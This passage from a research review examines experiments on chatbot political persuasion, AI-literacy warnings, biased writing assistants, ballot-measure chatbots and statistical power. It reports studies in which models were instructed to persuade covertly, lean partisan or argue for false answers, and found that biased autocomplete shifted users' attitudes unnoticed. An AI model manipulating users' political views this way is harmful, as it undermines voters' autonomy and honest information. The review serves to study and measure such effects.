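Two teams have instead used a random draw to decide who receives a warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

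| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 points |
| A notice that AI can be biased despite efforts to prevent it | Almost the same |
| A warning that ChatGPT's training data favours the other party | 0.93 points |
| The same warning, plus facts and a photo linking OpenAI's chief executive to the other party | 0.86 points |

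The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent (margin of error 16 to 40). It also reduced the share of people who completely abandoned the misconception from 34 to 22 per cent. Participants who saw it wrote more and argued back more, so they seem to have resisted the chatbot instead of ignoring it.

The warning made the chatbot in this experiment less effective at correcting mistakes. Politicians who call AI "woke" may similarly reduce a chatbot's influence on their supporters, whether it is misleading them or is right. Both warnings about the other party also made participants less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again.

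*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning mentioned no party. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers instructed both models to argue against the participant's position, or in a randomly chosen direction if the participant was near the middle.

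Across the two experiments, the warning reduced attitude change by 48 per cent, with a margin of error from about 37 to 60 per cent. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this made no significant difference. Trust in AI in general fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

The 48 per cent figure averages the percentage reductions from 32 separate comparisons. The average reduction was about 2 points, while people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so this is not a correction, but the size of the benefit is less certain than the published range implies. Some of the 8.4 points may not have been persuasion, since people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one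 when asked again. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion than these figures show.

General warnings had opposite results in the two studies, and the wording may explain why. DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice presented bias as a flaw that companies try to fix, and described AI systems as "helpful tools". Orchinik and Rand's warning said that a chatbot may have motives. Readers who suspect a motive have reason to doubt the whole argument, whereas they might check only a fact or two if they suspect an honest mistake. But the topics also differed. One study covered misconceptions on which economists mostly agree, and the other covered political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides.

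### Why noticing and warnings can have different effects

These results seem to contradict the finding by Fisher and colleagues that people who noticed the bias moved as much as people who missed it. Both can be true, partly because warnings are assigned at random, whereas noticing a bias is not. Suppose that noticing halves a chatbot's influence, but that only people who receive heavy-handed answers notice. If those answers would otherwise have moved them by six points, and milder answers move everyone else by three, both groups move by three points and noticing appears to have no effect.

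Timing also matters. A warning comes before the first argument, when participants can still read everything with suspicion. Fisher and colleagues asked about bias after participants had given their final opinions, and some may not have considered it until then.

Their experiment was also too small to settle the matter. Each biased chatbot had about 50 users from each party, and roughly half of them noticed the bias. With about 25 people who noticed and 25 who didn't, the difference between them would usually not have been statistically significant even if noticing had halved the chatbot's influence. If a warning did halve the influence, people could still move towards a bias they knew about.

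Warnings have failed in one other setting, where AI suggests words as people type. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. It influenced both what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

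Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, they report that participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position and that most participants were unaware of its bias. Warning them before or after they wrote did not help. The suggestions had less influence when participants only read them as plain text, so part of the effect came from writing with them. Williams-Ceci points out in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people already use such assistants in Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

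One possible reason for the difference is that a chatbot makes arguments, which a suspicious user can answer, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did. An autocomplete suggestion offers only the next few words, and people who accept it have stated the opinion as their own. If this explanation is right, warnings would help least where the bias is hardest to recognize as an argument. A chatbot's default lean may be such a case, because a warmer adjective or an omitted fact gives the user little to argue with.

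### Default lean, hidden instructions and old models

Most of these experiments tell us about instructed bias. Only Potter and colleagues measured how a default lean affects preferences between candidates.

| Experiment | Where the bias came from | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potter and colleagues | Default lean, with an instruction to give opinions | Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo | Preference between Biden and Trump |
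| Shu and colleagues | Default lean in one group, instructions in two others | GPT-4o | Opinions on social and political issues |
| Fisher and colleagues | Hidden instruction to respond as a partisan | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Opinions on obscure topics, a pretend budget |
| Wise and colleagues | Hidden instruction to frame the facts | GPT-4 Turbo | Opinion on defence spending |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Instruction to persuade, with or without a warning | GPT-4.1 | Beliefs about economics |
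| Orchinik and Rand | Instruction to persuade, with or without a warning | GPT-4.1, Grok 4.5 | Opinions on political issues |

Most of the models are old. Fisher and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from November 2023, and the three models that discussed Biden and Trump date from February to April 2024. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025. Only Grok 4.5 belongs to a recent generation, but it was instructed to persuade its users.

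The age of the models tested probably matters little for instructed bias, since newer models can follow such instructions at least as well. It matters more for a default lean, which can change from one model to the next. The shift of about two points towards Biden came from three outspoken chatbots in the spring of 2024, so a current chatbot could move voters less, or towards a different party.

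## What happens when voters use a chatbot as a voter guide?

People who ask a chatbot what a ballot measure would change usually want information rather than an argument for one side. Around the 2024 elections in the United States and Britain, four research teams gave people chatbots to provide this kind of information. Users generally became better informed, at least briefly, and none of the teams reported a clear shift towards one side that could only have come from using a chatbot. But the experiments could easily have missed effects as small as those of partisan chatbots in the American presidential race. Three of the four teams also used chatbots that drew on vetted sources, unlike the products most voters use.

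### What people learn

For their study *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 California voters in October 2024, a few weeks before the state voted on ten ballot measures. Each participant considered one of three measures: a higher minimum wage, wider powers for local rent control, or tougher penalties for some theft and drug crimes. The researchers randomly gave half the participants BallotBot, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the other half a web version of the state's official voter guide.

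BallotBot took its answers from the same guide using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. Both groups therefore had the same information and differed only in how they accessed it.

Participants answered five multiple-choice questions with the chatbot or guide open, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. When the answer was deep in the guide, guide users got 76 per cent right and BallotBot users about 89 per cent. When it was on the first page or two, the groups did equally well.

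The quiz was open-book, and about a third of the messages to BallotBot were quiz questions that participants had pasted in, so the result partly measures how well GPT-4o mini searches a document. A week later, participants took a similar quiz without the chatbot or the guide, and the two groups scored about the same. The guide group got 66 per cent right, and the BallotBot group scored 0.3 percentage points lower, with a margin of error from 3.6 points lower to 3.0 points higher.

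BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer to the harder questions. Ash and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped people judge their own performance, but the result doesn't show that users got better at recognising their errors. Wrong answers and overconfidence both fell by about 14 points, while average confidence barely changed, so users may have been overconfident less often because they made fewer mistakes.

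The chatbot may have made research feel easier for people who knew little about their measure. Ash and colleagues asked participants how much money they would want for answering one more question. Among less informed people who had just seen their quiz score, guide users asked for 47 cents on average, and BallotBot users asked for about 6 cents less. This difference did not appear among less informed people who had not seen their score, or in the sample as a whole.

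Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and two colleagues tested whether a chatbot could teach people where the parties stand. They ran three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who belonged to no party, according to the university's news service (Macdonald, 2026). The chatbot discussed each participant's priorities, using party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Participants' understanding of party positions improved by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and by about 4 points on others.

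The fourth team, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), tested ordinary language models in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. They had 1,147 people in Britain research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the rest used a search engine. Before and after the research, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with true and false statements on all four topics.

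In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, chatbot users and search users both came to believe true statements slightly more and false ones slightly less, by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points. Chatbot users needed about 18 minutes and search users about 20. The institute concludes that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated".

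The claim that chatbots worked "as effectively" as search is a little stronger than the data allow. In the statistical model, research had an average benefit of 0.26, and the chatbots' advantage over search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. Showing that the two methods were equivalent would require the whole plausible range to fit inside that band, but it is more than twice as wide. Search could still be better by up to about a third of the average benefit, or chatbots by up to half. The experiment is good evidence that chatbots did not leave people misinformed, but weaker evidence that they matched search exactly.

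### How the Californians voted

After election day, Ash and colleagues asked their participants whether and how they had voted. The table includes 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors. Each interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Guide group | Difference in the BallotBot group | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
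| Voted on the assigned measure | 85% | −0.7 points | −5.2 to 3.8 |
| Voted for president | 93% | −2.3 points | −5.8 to 1.2 |
| Voted yes on the minimum wage | 66% | +1.0 points | −10.0 to 12.0 |
| Voted yes on rent control | 53% | +8.6 points | −4.7 to 21.9 |
| Voted yes on tougher penalties | 53% | +9.0 points | −3.3 to 21.3 |

Every interval includes zero, so none of the differences is statistically significant. But the interval for rent control also includes a swing of more than 20 points towards yes, which could change the result of most referendums. The last three rows each include only 218 to 262 people. With groups that small, the researchers had a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect on one measure only if it was at least about 16 to 19 points. They would have needed almost 20,000 voters to detect a two-point effect on one measure, which is roughly what Harris gained from a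 chatbot instructed to win votes.

Combining the three measures narrows the range of uncertainty. Voting yes on a higher minimum wage or rent control is usually the left-wing choice, while voting yes on tougher penalties is usually the right-wing one. When the three differences are grouped by political side, they average almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. BallotBot therefore showed no sign of a political lean, though it could have had a small one. If anything, its users were about six points more likely to vote yes whatever the measure, but that could be due to chance.

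The experiment tests whether chatting with BallotBot about the official voter guide changes votes more than reading the guide does. Even a precise estimate of zero would therefore not show that the chatbot has no effect on votes. If the official arguments persuaded ten in every hundred voters to oppose rent control, whether they read them in the guide or heard them from BallotBot, the difference between the groups would be zero even though the arguments had changed many votes in both.

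Only 913 of the 1,463 participants completed the survey after the election, and those who dropped out were about four years younger on average, so the people who answered may not represent the whole group. Participants also reported their own votes. *Pre-Analisys Plan* (2024), which set out the researchers' methods just before the experiment, describes two surveys, so the third, which asked about votes, seems to have been added later.

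Sevi and colleagues had more participants, with about 2,000 in their largest experiment, which took place close to the presidential election. Sevi told Macdonald that they found "little effect on party preference or voting intention". Their preprint, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), reports "weaker effects" on vote preferences and party evaluations than on knowledge.

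An experiment can miss a small effect. If 2,000 people split into two equal groups and choose between two candidates, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is a little over four percentage points each way. Such an experiment can rule out the shifts of eight to ten points that partisan chatbots produced in Canada, but it could miss a shift of two. Sevi suggests that polarisation kept young Americans from moving towards a party. She plans to repeat the work in Canada, where she thinks the result may differ.

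### Movement that an average hides

A balanced chatbot ought to move different people in different directions. If 100 young voters learn where the parties stand, eight might discover that they are closer to the Democrats than they thought, and eight that they are closer to the Republicans. The average preference would then stay the same even though sixteen people had changed their minds. The average is therefore a poor measure of whether chatbots influence individual voters, though it is the right one for predicting who wins an election.

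An experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election tested whether a chatbot helped people choose candidates who shared their views. Researchers built the chatbot on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American elections, and compared its users with people who consulted whatever source they preferred. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, the chatbot's users chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely and felt less hostile towards the other party.

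*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports as its main result that users rated the chatbot as accurate and unbiased. Like other ratings of perceived slant, these are weak evidence of neutrality. The closer match between users' views and their candidates is more informative, though Stanford Impact Labs reports only the direction of this change, not its size. The change suggests that balanced information can affect individual choices without an obvious gain for either party.

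Research on conventional voting advice applications supports the same conclusion. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues ran two experiments during Britain's 2024 general election, one of them inside an application in public use. Users' party preferences shifted towards the parties the application recommended, and the advice affected how undecided people voted. *BallotBot* explained a measure without recommending a side, which may be one reason why a clear effect on votes is harder to find.

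These results also suggest how a chatbot's default lean could affect an election. If people move towards the party that appears to match their views, a chatbot could send them to the wrong party without arguing for it, by misstating the parties' positions or by favouring one of several good matches, as some did in Japan. None of the experiments with balanced chatbots tested this, because the researchers had tried to remove the errors that would cause it.

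The Ballotpedia chatbot also raised people's intention to vote, whereas BallotBot had no clear effect on reported turnout. These findings are compatible because people often intend to vote and then don't. The studies also used different comparison groups. BallotBot's had an official guide, which may encourage voting as much as a chatbot does. In that group, 93 per cent reported voting for president, so there was little room for BallotBot to raise turnout.

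*The "opinion matching effect" (OME)* cites a review of 22 studies in nine countries, which found that conventional voting advice applications significantly raised turnout. But Germann and colleagues found no effect on turnout in their experiments. Studies without random assignment could easily overstate the effect, since keen voters are probably the most likely to use these tools.

### Search engines move people too

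The British experiment is the only one of the four that compared ordinary chatbots with a search engine, the source many voters would otherwise use. Luettgau and colleagues asked participants about facts and also how far they agreed with progressive and conservative opinions on the four topics. After researching a topic, people agreed more with the progressive opinions and less with the conservative ones. These shifts were about the same size with chatbots as with search.

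The shift also appeared among search users, which suggests causes other than a left-leaning model, such as the material available online or the researchers' choice of topics and statements. If everyone had used a chatbot, the shift would have looked like the model's effect. Some of the movement towards Biden that Potter and colleagues found could have similar causes.

The British result does not rule out that chatbots have a political lean of their own. In the statistical model, research moved opinions in a progressive direction by 0.23, and using a chatbot added 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.12 to 0.16. An effect of 0.16 would add substantially to the shift. The experiment also did not measure voting intentions.

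In a separate study of 1,711 people, the same team instructed GPT-4o either to persuade participants or to agree with them. Neither instruction made a significant difference to how well people told true statements from false ones. This shows that people did not become misinformed on average, but the chatbot may still have persuaded some of them, so the result does not necessarily contradict the large British persuasion study by Hackenburg, who was also a lead author of this one. The persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so about half of its users heard the case for what they already believed. If it pushed some people towards a true statement and others away from it, the effects on average accuracy would largely cancel out.

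### Vetted sources and everyday products

The Ballotpedia guide, BallotBot and the chatbot for young voters all drew on sources that the researchers had selected. The researchers had good reason to do this, because standard models regularly made up party positions when the project started, especially on niche issues, according to a social media post by Velez, one of Sevi's co-authors. In about one message in nine, BallotBot told the user that the information wasn't available.

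Commercial chatbots have since become more accurate. In *AI and Elections*, the American pro-democracy organisation States United reports two rounds of tests in which it put voters' questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI. In late 2025, 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 per cent of Google's contained errors. By early 2026, it found no verifiable factual errors in either, but many answers were incomplete, and the chatbots did not consistently direct voters to official state sources.

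Luettgau and colleagues tested models much closer to everyday products, but the models in their experiment generally did not search the web, as the newest chatbots do. Search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the links, so repeating the experiment today would partly mean comparing one AI with another. The team behind the Ballotpedia guide plans to compare VoteMate, a nonpartisan voting assistant, with leading commercial models on accuracy, neutrality and which questions they will answer.

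People may also want advice from the chatbot on their phone about how to beat a candidate, which is very different from looking up a ballot measure in an official guide. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who asked Claude for links to progressive groups and for strategic voting options. She wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, in the primary for mayor of Los Angeles, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of the city council member Nithya Raman. This advice is not evidence of a political lean, because it served a goal that Taylor had stated.

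## Are less confident voters easier to sway?

Nobody has yet shown that voters who doubt their own political judgement are easier for a chatbot to sway. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that people switch more readily from answers they are unsure of, but it comes from questions about subjects such as physics and probability. The political experiments instead compared people by interest in politics, knowledge, age or trust in AI, and most were too small to show which groups were swayed more.

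### Why self-doubt might matter

Psychologists who study attitude certainty have generally found that people are less likely to change an opinion when they are sure of it. People who are sure have often thought about the subject before and have arguments ready, whereas someone less sure may have no reply to a chatbot's third or fourth point.

Research on advice-taking has found a similar pattern. In a typical experiment, people answer a question, hear an adviser's answer and then decide whether to revise their own. They tend to give the advice more weight when they are less sure of themselves. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) relied on this tendency in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In two of their four experiments, the last conversation was about a question on which the participant had little confidence, to make persuasion as easy as possible to observe.

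Taking more advice when in doubt is sensible. Suppose two voters both start at 40 on a preference scale from 0 to 100, and a chatbot's case, taken at face value, would put them at 60. A voter who gives her own view four-fifths of the weight ends up at 44 (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60), while one who gives both views equal weight ends up at 50. These weights depend on how reliable each voter thinks she is compared with the chatbot, so someone who distrusts her own judgement but distrusts chatbots even more will hardly change her view.

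Goodman's prediction draws on a chess experiment that Chong and colleagues published in 2022. Players received suggestions from an AI, and the researchers measured their confidence in the AI and in themselves separately. Players' self-confidence predicted whether they accepted the suggestions, but their confidence in the AI did not. Players also often blamed themselves for bad results, which lowered their self-confidence and led them to rely even more on an AI that was performing poorly.

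Jones and colleagues found that when participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they became less willing to follow an AI that had been wrong every time. Without that feedback, they followed it about as readily as one that had always been right. Voters almost never get this feedback, since nobody tells them afterwards which candidate was the correct choice.

### Why it might not

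John Zaller's account of persuasion, in which people must receive a message before they can accept it, gives one reason for doubt. People who pay little attention to politics may find it harder to resist a political message, but they are also less likely to come across it. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it once received | Change their minds |
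|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

Everyone in an experiment receives the message, so the least attentive people would seem twelve times as persuadable as the most attentive. In a real campaign, both groups would change their minds rarely and at almost the same rate, while moderately attentive people would do so most often.

People who find politics confusing probably follow it less, although self-confidence and attention are not the same. Chatbots may narrow the gap in who receives political messages. Atkinson and Saproza argue that chatbots can reach people who would never open a voting advice application, because companies have built chatbots into services such as WhatsApp and Google search.

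Party identity is another reason to doubt that less confident voters are easier to sway. A voter who distrusts her own judgement can rely on her party's instead, as the court clerk in the earlier example may have done for thirty years. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, those people argued back more and changed their views less. The warning's effect did not differ significantly with how much people said they knew about the topic, or between the strongest partisans and others, although the experiment could have missed a large difference.

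### Sure of an answer, or sure of oneself?

The experiments by Jones and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on confidence and AI persuasion. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to that size. They chose between two answers and rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100 per cent. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

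In all four experiments, people who had been more confident in their answer were less likely to switch to the adviser's. For each additional 10 points of confidence, the odds of switching were 11 to 24 per cent lower.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the adviser had no influence. A person barely leaning towards one of two answers may well pick the other when asked again. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as half the gap between a person's confidence and 100 per cent, so someone who was 20 per cent confident would switch 40 per cent of the time, and someone who was 95 per cent confident would switch 2.5 per cent of the time. They subtracted this baseline when testing whether the AI persuaded people at all, but apparently not when relating confidence to switching.

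The result also depends on how one measures persuasion. Among participants who received no feedback, the AI changed the answers of 89 per cent when they had started out about 23 per cent confident, and of about 44 per cent when they had started out 95 per cent confident. Yet the average shift in confidence towards the AI's answer was almost as large in the second case (35 to 42 points) as in the first (43 to 46). Highly confident people had further to move, so the same push left many of them on their original side. (These figures come from separate experiments, and in the second the AI always argued for a false answer.)

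For elections, vote switching is the outcome that matters. A chatbot that shifted every voter's views by the same amount would still change more votes among people with weak preferences. They would be no more open to its arguments than other voters, but a smaller shift would be enough to change their vote.

Confidence mainly made people harder to persuade when they were already right. Among participants who started with the correct answer, the predicted rate of persuasion by an AI fell from 82 per cent for those who were 50 per cent confident to 60 per cent for those who were 90 per cent confident. Among those who started with the wrong answer, it fell only from 83 to 77 per cent, a decline that could be due to chance. High confidence was also a poor sign of knowledge, since 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. A choice between candidates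 has no correct answer, so it is unclear whether confident voters would resist persuasion like the participants who started out right or like those who started out wrong.

These ratings all measure confidence in a single answer, which is closer to attitude certainty than to political self-confidence. The experiments also recorded two broader characteristics that come closer to describing a type of person.

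Jones and colleagues tested ten traits, including need for cognition, a person's inclination to think hard about things. Across the first three experiments, the AI was about 4 percentage points less likely to persuade people whose need for cognition was one standard deviation higher. They adjusted this figure for initial confidence, so it does not simply reflect careful thinkers being surer of their answers. After a correction for the number of tests, the link with switching narrowly missed statistical significance, but the link with changes in confidence remained significant.

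The other measure was how much expertise people thought they had in physics, logic and probability. This is the closest measure in these experiments to political self-confidence, because people rated themselves in a whole field. Participants who rated themselves higher answered more accurately and were slightly more confident, but they were no harder to persuade.

That result is weak evidence against the claim that unsure voters are easier to sway. The conversations may have affected how participants later described their expertise and thinking habits, and all participants in the three experiments were students at one university. Jones and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to subjects such as politics, where people's views are part of their identity.

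### Who moved in the political experiments

To find out who was easiest to persuade, Lin and colleagues used a method called a causal forest, which repeatedly divides participants by characteristics such as age or income to separate those who responded strongly to the chatbot from those who responded weakly. In Canada, the divisions relied most on trust in AI, and people with more trust were persuaded more. In Poland, they relied most on age, and older people were persuaded less. The analysis did not include political self-confidence.

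The researchers built the forest with one part of the data and estimated the effects with the rest, which helps to exclude patterns that arose by chance. But they had not planned the analysis in advance. The ranking also reflects how often the software used a characteristic, which can differ from how much it matters. A characteristic with many possible values, such as age in years, gives the software more places to divide the sample. Age may really matter in some countries and trust in AI in others, or the ranking may be unstable.

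In their experiment with outspoken chatbots that leaned towards Biden, Potter and colleagues also looked at trust in AI, which they judged by whether people were more excited or more concerned about its growing use. They also compared people who followed political news fairly closely with people who didn't.

| Participants | Support for Biden before | Support for Biden after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
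| Followed political news | 51.3% | 52.7% | +1.4 points |
| Did not follow political news | 49.3% | 51.4% | +2.1 points |
| Trusted AI | 49.1% | 51.7% | +2.6 points |
| Did not trust AI | 48.0% | 49.0% | +1.0 points |

According to the published account, people who trusted AI were more likely to change, and the averages point that way. But Potter and colleagues tested whether each group changed, not whether one group changed more than another. Their test statistics imply a gap of 1.6 points between the two trust groups, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points either way. The gap between the two interest groups was 0.7 points, with a margin of about 1.8. Either gap could therefore be due to chance. These figures also reflect changes from before to after the conversation, without a comparison group for each type of person.

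Participants who were neutral between Biden and Trump moved the most, from 50 to 54.2 per cent for Biden on average. This fits the idea that loosely held preferences shift easily. But neutrality doesn't measure self-confidence, since a voter who trusts his own judgement may simply dislike both candidates.

People who know little about a topic may also be easier to sway. Fisher and colleagues repeated their analysis of obscure political topics using only participants who said they had known nothing about the topic, and the results did not change. A biased chatbot can therefore help form an opinion as well as change one. But this analysis did not compare uninformed people with informed ones, so it doesn't show that the uninformed moved further. Few participants would have known much about topics such as covenant marriage or the Lacey Act.

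### Less engaged voters may have more to gain

If unsure voters do follow chatbots more readily, they will also follow good advice more readily. In the German simulation by Atkinson and Saproza, the predicted improvement in the match between voters' views and their party was 43 per cent larger for people with the lowest interest in politics than for those with the highest. It was 32 per cent larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

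These voters had chosen parties that fitted their views less well, so their choices had more room to improve. Nobody in the study received the advice, and a voter with no interest in politics might never ask for it. Compared with the matching formula, Gemini's advice was no worse for people with little political interest or education than for anyone else, so its tilt towards the AfD doesn't seem to have made its advice especially poor for them. A tilt could still affect such voters more if they were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice.

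The German chatbot study by Zhu and colleagues did involve real conversations. People with moderately low political self-confidence reported a benefit, and people with less education were more likely to feel informed. But 88 per cent of the participants had already used Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's main voting advice application, compared with an estimated 37 per cent of eligible voters, so even the less confident participants were probably more engaged than many voters who find politics confusing.

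*In Pursuit of Informed Voters*, by a Dutch team (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026), found no such difference. The team added a chatbot with prepared, balanced answers to a copy of a popular voting advice application. In a first experiment with 93 students, it made people feel more knowledgeable but did not improve their scores on factual questions. A second experiment, with 144 people from more varied backgrounds, largely replicated these results and found similar effects at different levels of political sophistication, a combination of education, knowledge and interest.

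Kamoen and colleagues saw good arguments that a chatbot could have either a larger or a smaller effect on less sophisticated users. These users have more trouble understanding political statements, so a chatbot has more to explain to them, but they may also find it harder to work out what to ask. The experiment was too small to settle which argument is right. If its 144 participants were divided equally by tool and by sophistication, each of the four groups would contain 36 people. The researchers would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the chatbot's effect differed between the two levels of sophistication by almost a full standard deviation.

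### Why the difference is hard to detect

An experiment can measure an average effect well and still reveal little about who moved. The standard error of an estimate describes how much it would vary by luck if researchers repeated the experiment with new people. It shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. Suppose the standard error of the main effect is *s*. Each half of the sample has half as many people, so the standard error of the effect within that half is √2 × *s*. A comparison of the two halves carries the uncertainty of both:

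Standard error of the difference = √[(√2 *s*)² + (√2 *s*)²] = 2*s*

The difference between the halves therefore has twice the standard error of the main effect, and it is usually smaller than the main effect. If it is half the size, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error, so researchers need 4² = 16 times as many people to detect it as reliably.

In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the gap in candidate preference between the Harris and Trump groups was 2.88 points, with a standard error of 0.44. If the researchers had split participants into a more confident half and a less confident half, the standard error of the difference between the halves would have been about 0.88. An experiment has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, so this one could have reliably detected a difference only if it was about 2.5 points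 or more. That would mean a gap of about 4.1 points among the less confident and 1.6 points among the more confident.

A difference of 1.4 points, half the size of the main effect, would still be important, but the experiment had little more than a one in three chance of detecting it. About 420 people would have been enough for a four in five chance of detecting the main effect. Having the same chance of detecting a difference half that size would take sixteen times as many people, or about 6,700, almost three times the 2,306 who took part.

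Only an estimate above about 1.7 points would have been statistically significant in the experiment, so if the true difference was 1.4 points, any significant result would have overstated it.

These calculations are optimistic because they assume that half the sample lacks confidence and that the researchers know which half. If only one participant in five lacked confidence, the smallest difference that the experiment could reliably detect would rise from 2.5 to about 3.1 points. And if a single survey question put one person in five into the wrong half, the observed difference would be only 60 per cent of the true one, and researchers would need almost three times as many people to detect it.

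The same arithmetic applies to findings of no difference between groups. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest warning reduced persuasion by 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Judging by the published standard errors, comparing two halves of the sample could reliably detect only a difference of nearly half a point or more, which is larger than the warning's whole effect. Their result for self-reported knowledge is therefore compatible with the warning working well in one half of the sample and barely at all in the other.

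### How a false difference can appear

Small samples can hide real differences between confident and unsure voters, and the timing of questions can create false ones. If researchers ask about confidence after the conversation, as Goodman did, persuasion may have caused the doubt. If everyone began equally confident and the chatbot persuaded half of them, who then felt less sure of themselves, a survey at the end would wrongly suggest that unsure people had been easier to persuade. Fisher and colleagues warned of a similar problem with their question about whether the chatbot had been biased, because the conversation influenced the answers.

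Dividing people into "high" and "low" groups at the median is also a problem because it treats someone just above the line like the most confident person in the sample, and the result can depend on where the line falls. Lin and colleagues divided Harris supporters this way by their stated likelihood of voting. Among those who started below 100 per cent, likelihood ended up 5.2 points higher after the Harris chatbot than after the Trump chatbot, compared with 0.5 points among those who started at 100 per cent. When the researchers used the whole scale, the decline in the effect as initial likelihood rose was not statistically significant.

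The gap between the two groups doesn't show that hesitant voters are easier to sway, because people who start at 100 per cent cannot go higher. Comparing voters by self-confidence would have the same problem if many confident voters were firm partisans.

Researchers who test many characteristics will also find some differences by chance. If none of the 19 characteristics on the Canadian list made any difference, and the researchers tested each one independently at the usual 5 per cent threshold, they would have a 62 per cent chance of at least one false finding. The causal forest is not a set of 19 separate tests, and estimating effects on fresh data gives some protection against false findings. But trust in AI came first out of 19 characteristics, so chance may still have contributed to its ranking.

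Even if chatbots do sway confident and unconfident voters by different amounts, the difference could have another cause, such as age, knowledge or trust in AI. Simply adding age to a statistical model would not solve this, because it adjusts only for average differences in preferences between older and younger people. The researchers would also have to let the chatbot's effect vary with age, knowledge and trust. Each of these additions makes the estimate for self-confidence less certain.

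### An experiment that could answer the question

In a better experiment, researchers would survey participants at least a week before the conversation. They would ask several questions about how far participants trust their own political judgement, since a single question is too unreliable. They would also test participants' political knowledge, ask how sure they are of their choice in the race, and record their age, party ties and trust in AI.

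The researchers would then randomly assign participants to a chatbot with the default lean of a popular product or to one made as neutral as possible. Both chatbots would discuss the same race. The neutral chatbot would be hard to make, as Fisher and colleagues found with theirs. A third group could talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade, which would show whether unsure voters respond differently to instructed bias.

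Measuring confidence beforehand would show whether less confident people move further, but not whether their lack of confidence is the reason. To test that, researchers could also randomly assign participants an easy or a hard politics quiz, on subjects the chatbot wouldn't discuss, and show everyone their real score. If the chatbot then moved people further after the hard quiz, lower confidence would be a likely cause. But a bad quiz score is not the same as years of feeling that politics is too complicated, so researchers would still need to measure people's confidence beforehand.

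The researchers would register one main prediction in advance, along with the smallest difference they would consider important. If a chatbot's default lean moves preferences by two points on average, they might want to detect a one-point difference between the more and less confident halves of the sample. With the precision of the American experiment, comparing two chatbots this way would take about 14,000 people. That is a large sample, but Hackenburg and colleagues recruited almost 77,000 people for their British study.

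Measuring knowledge and confidence separately would let the researchers distinguish the court clerk, who knows a lot but doubts herself, from the bar owner, who knows little but doesn't doubt himself. If the chatbot moved people like the clerk further than equally knowledgeable people who trusted their own judgement, that would support the claim about self-confidence. If it moved people like the bar owner further than people like the clerk, and confidence made no difference among people who knew the same amount, the voters at risk would be the uninformed, including many who feel sure of themselves.

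## Do the shifts last, and do they turn into votes?
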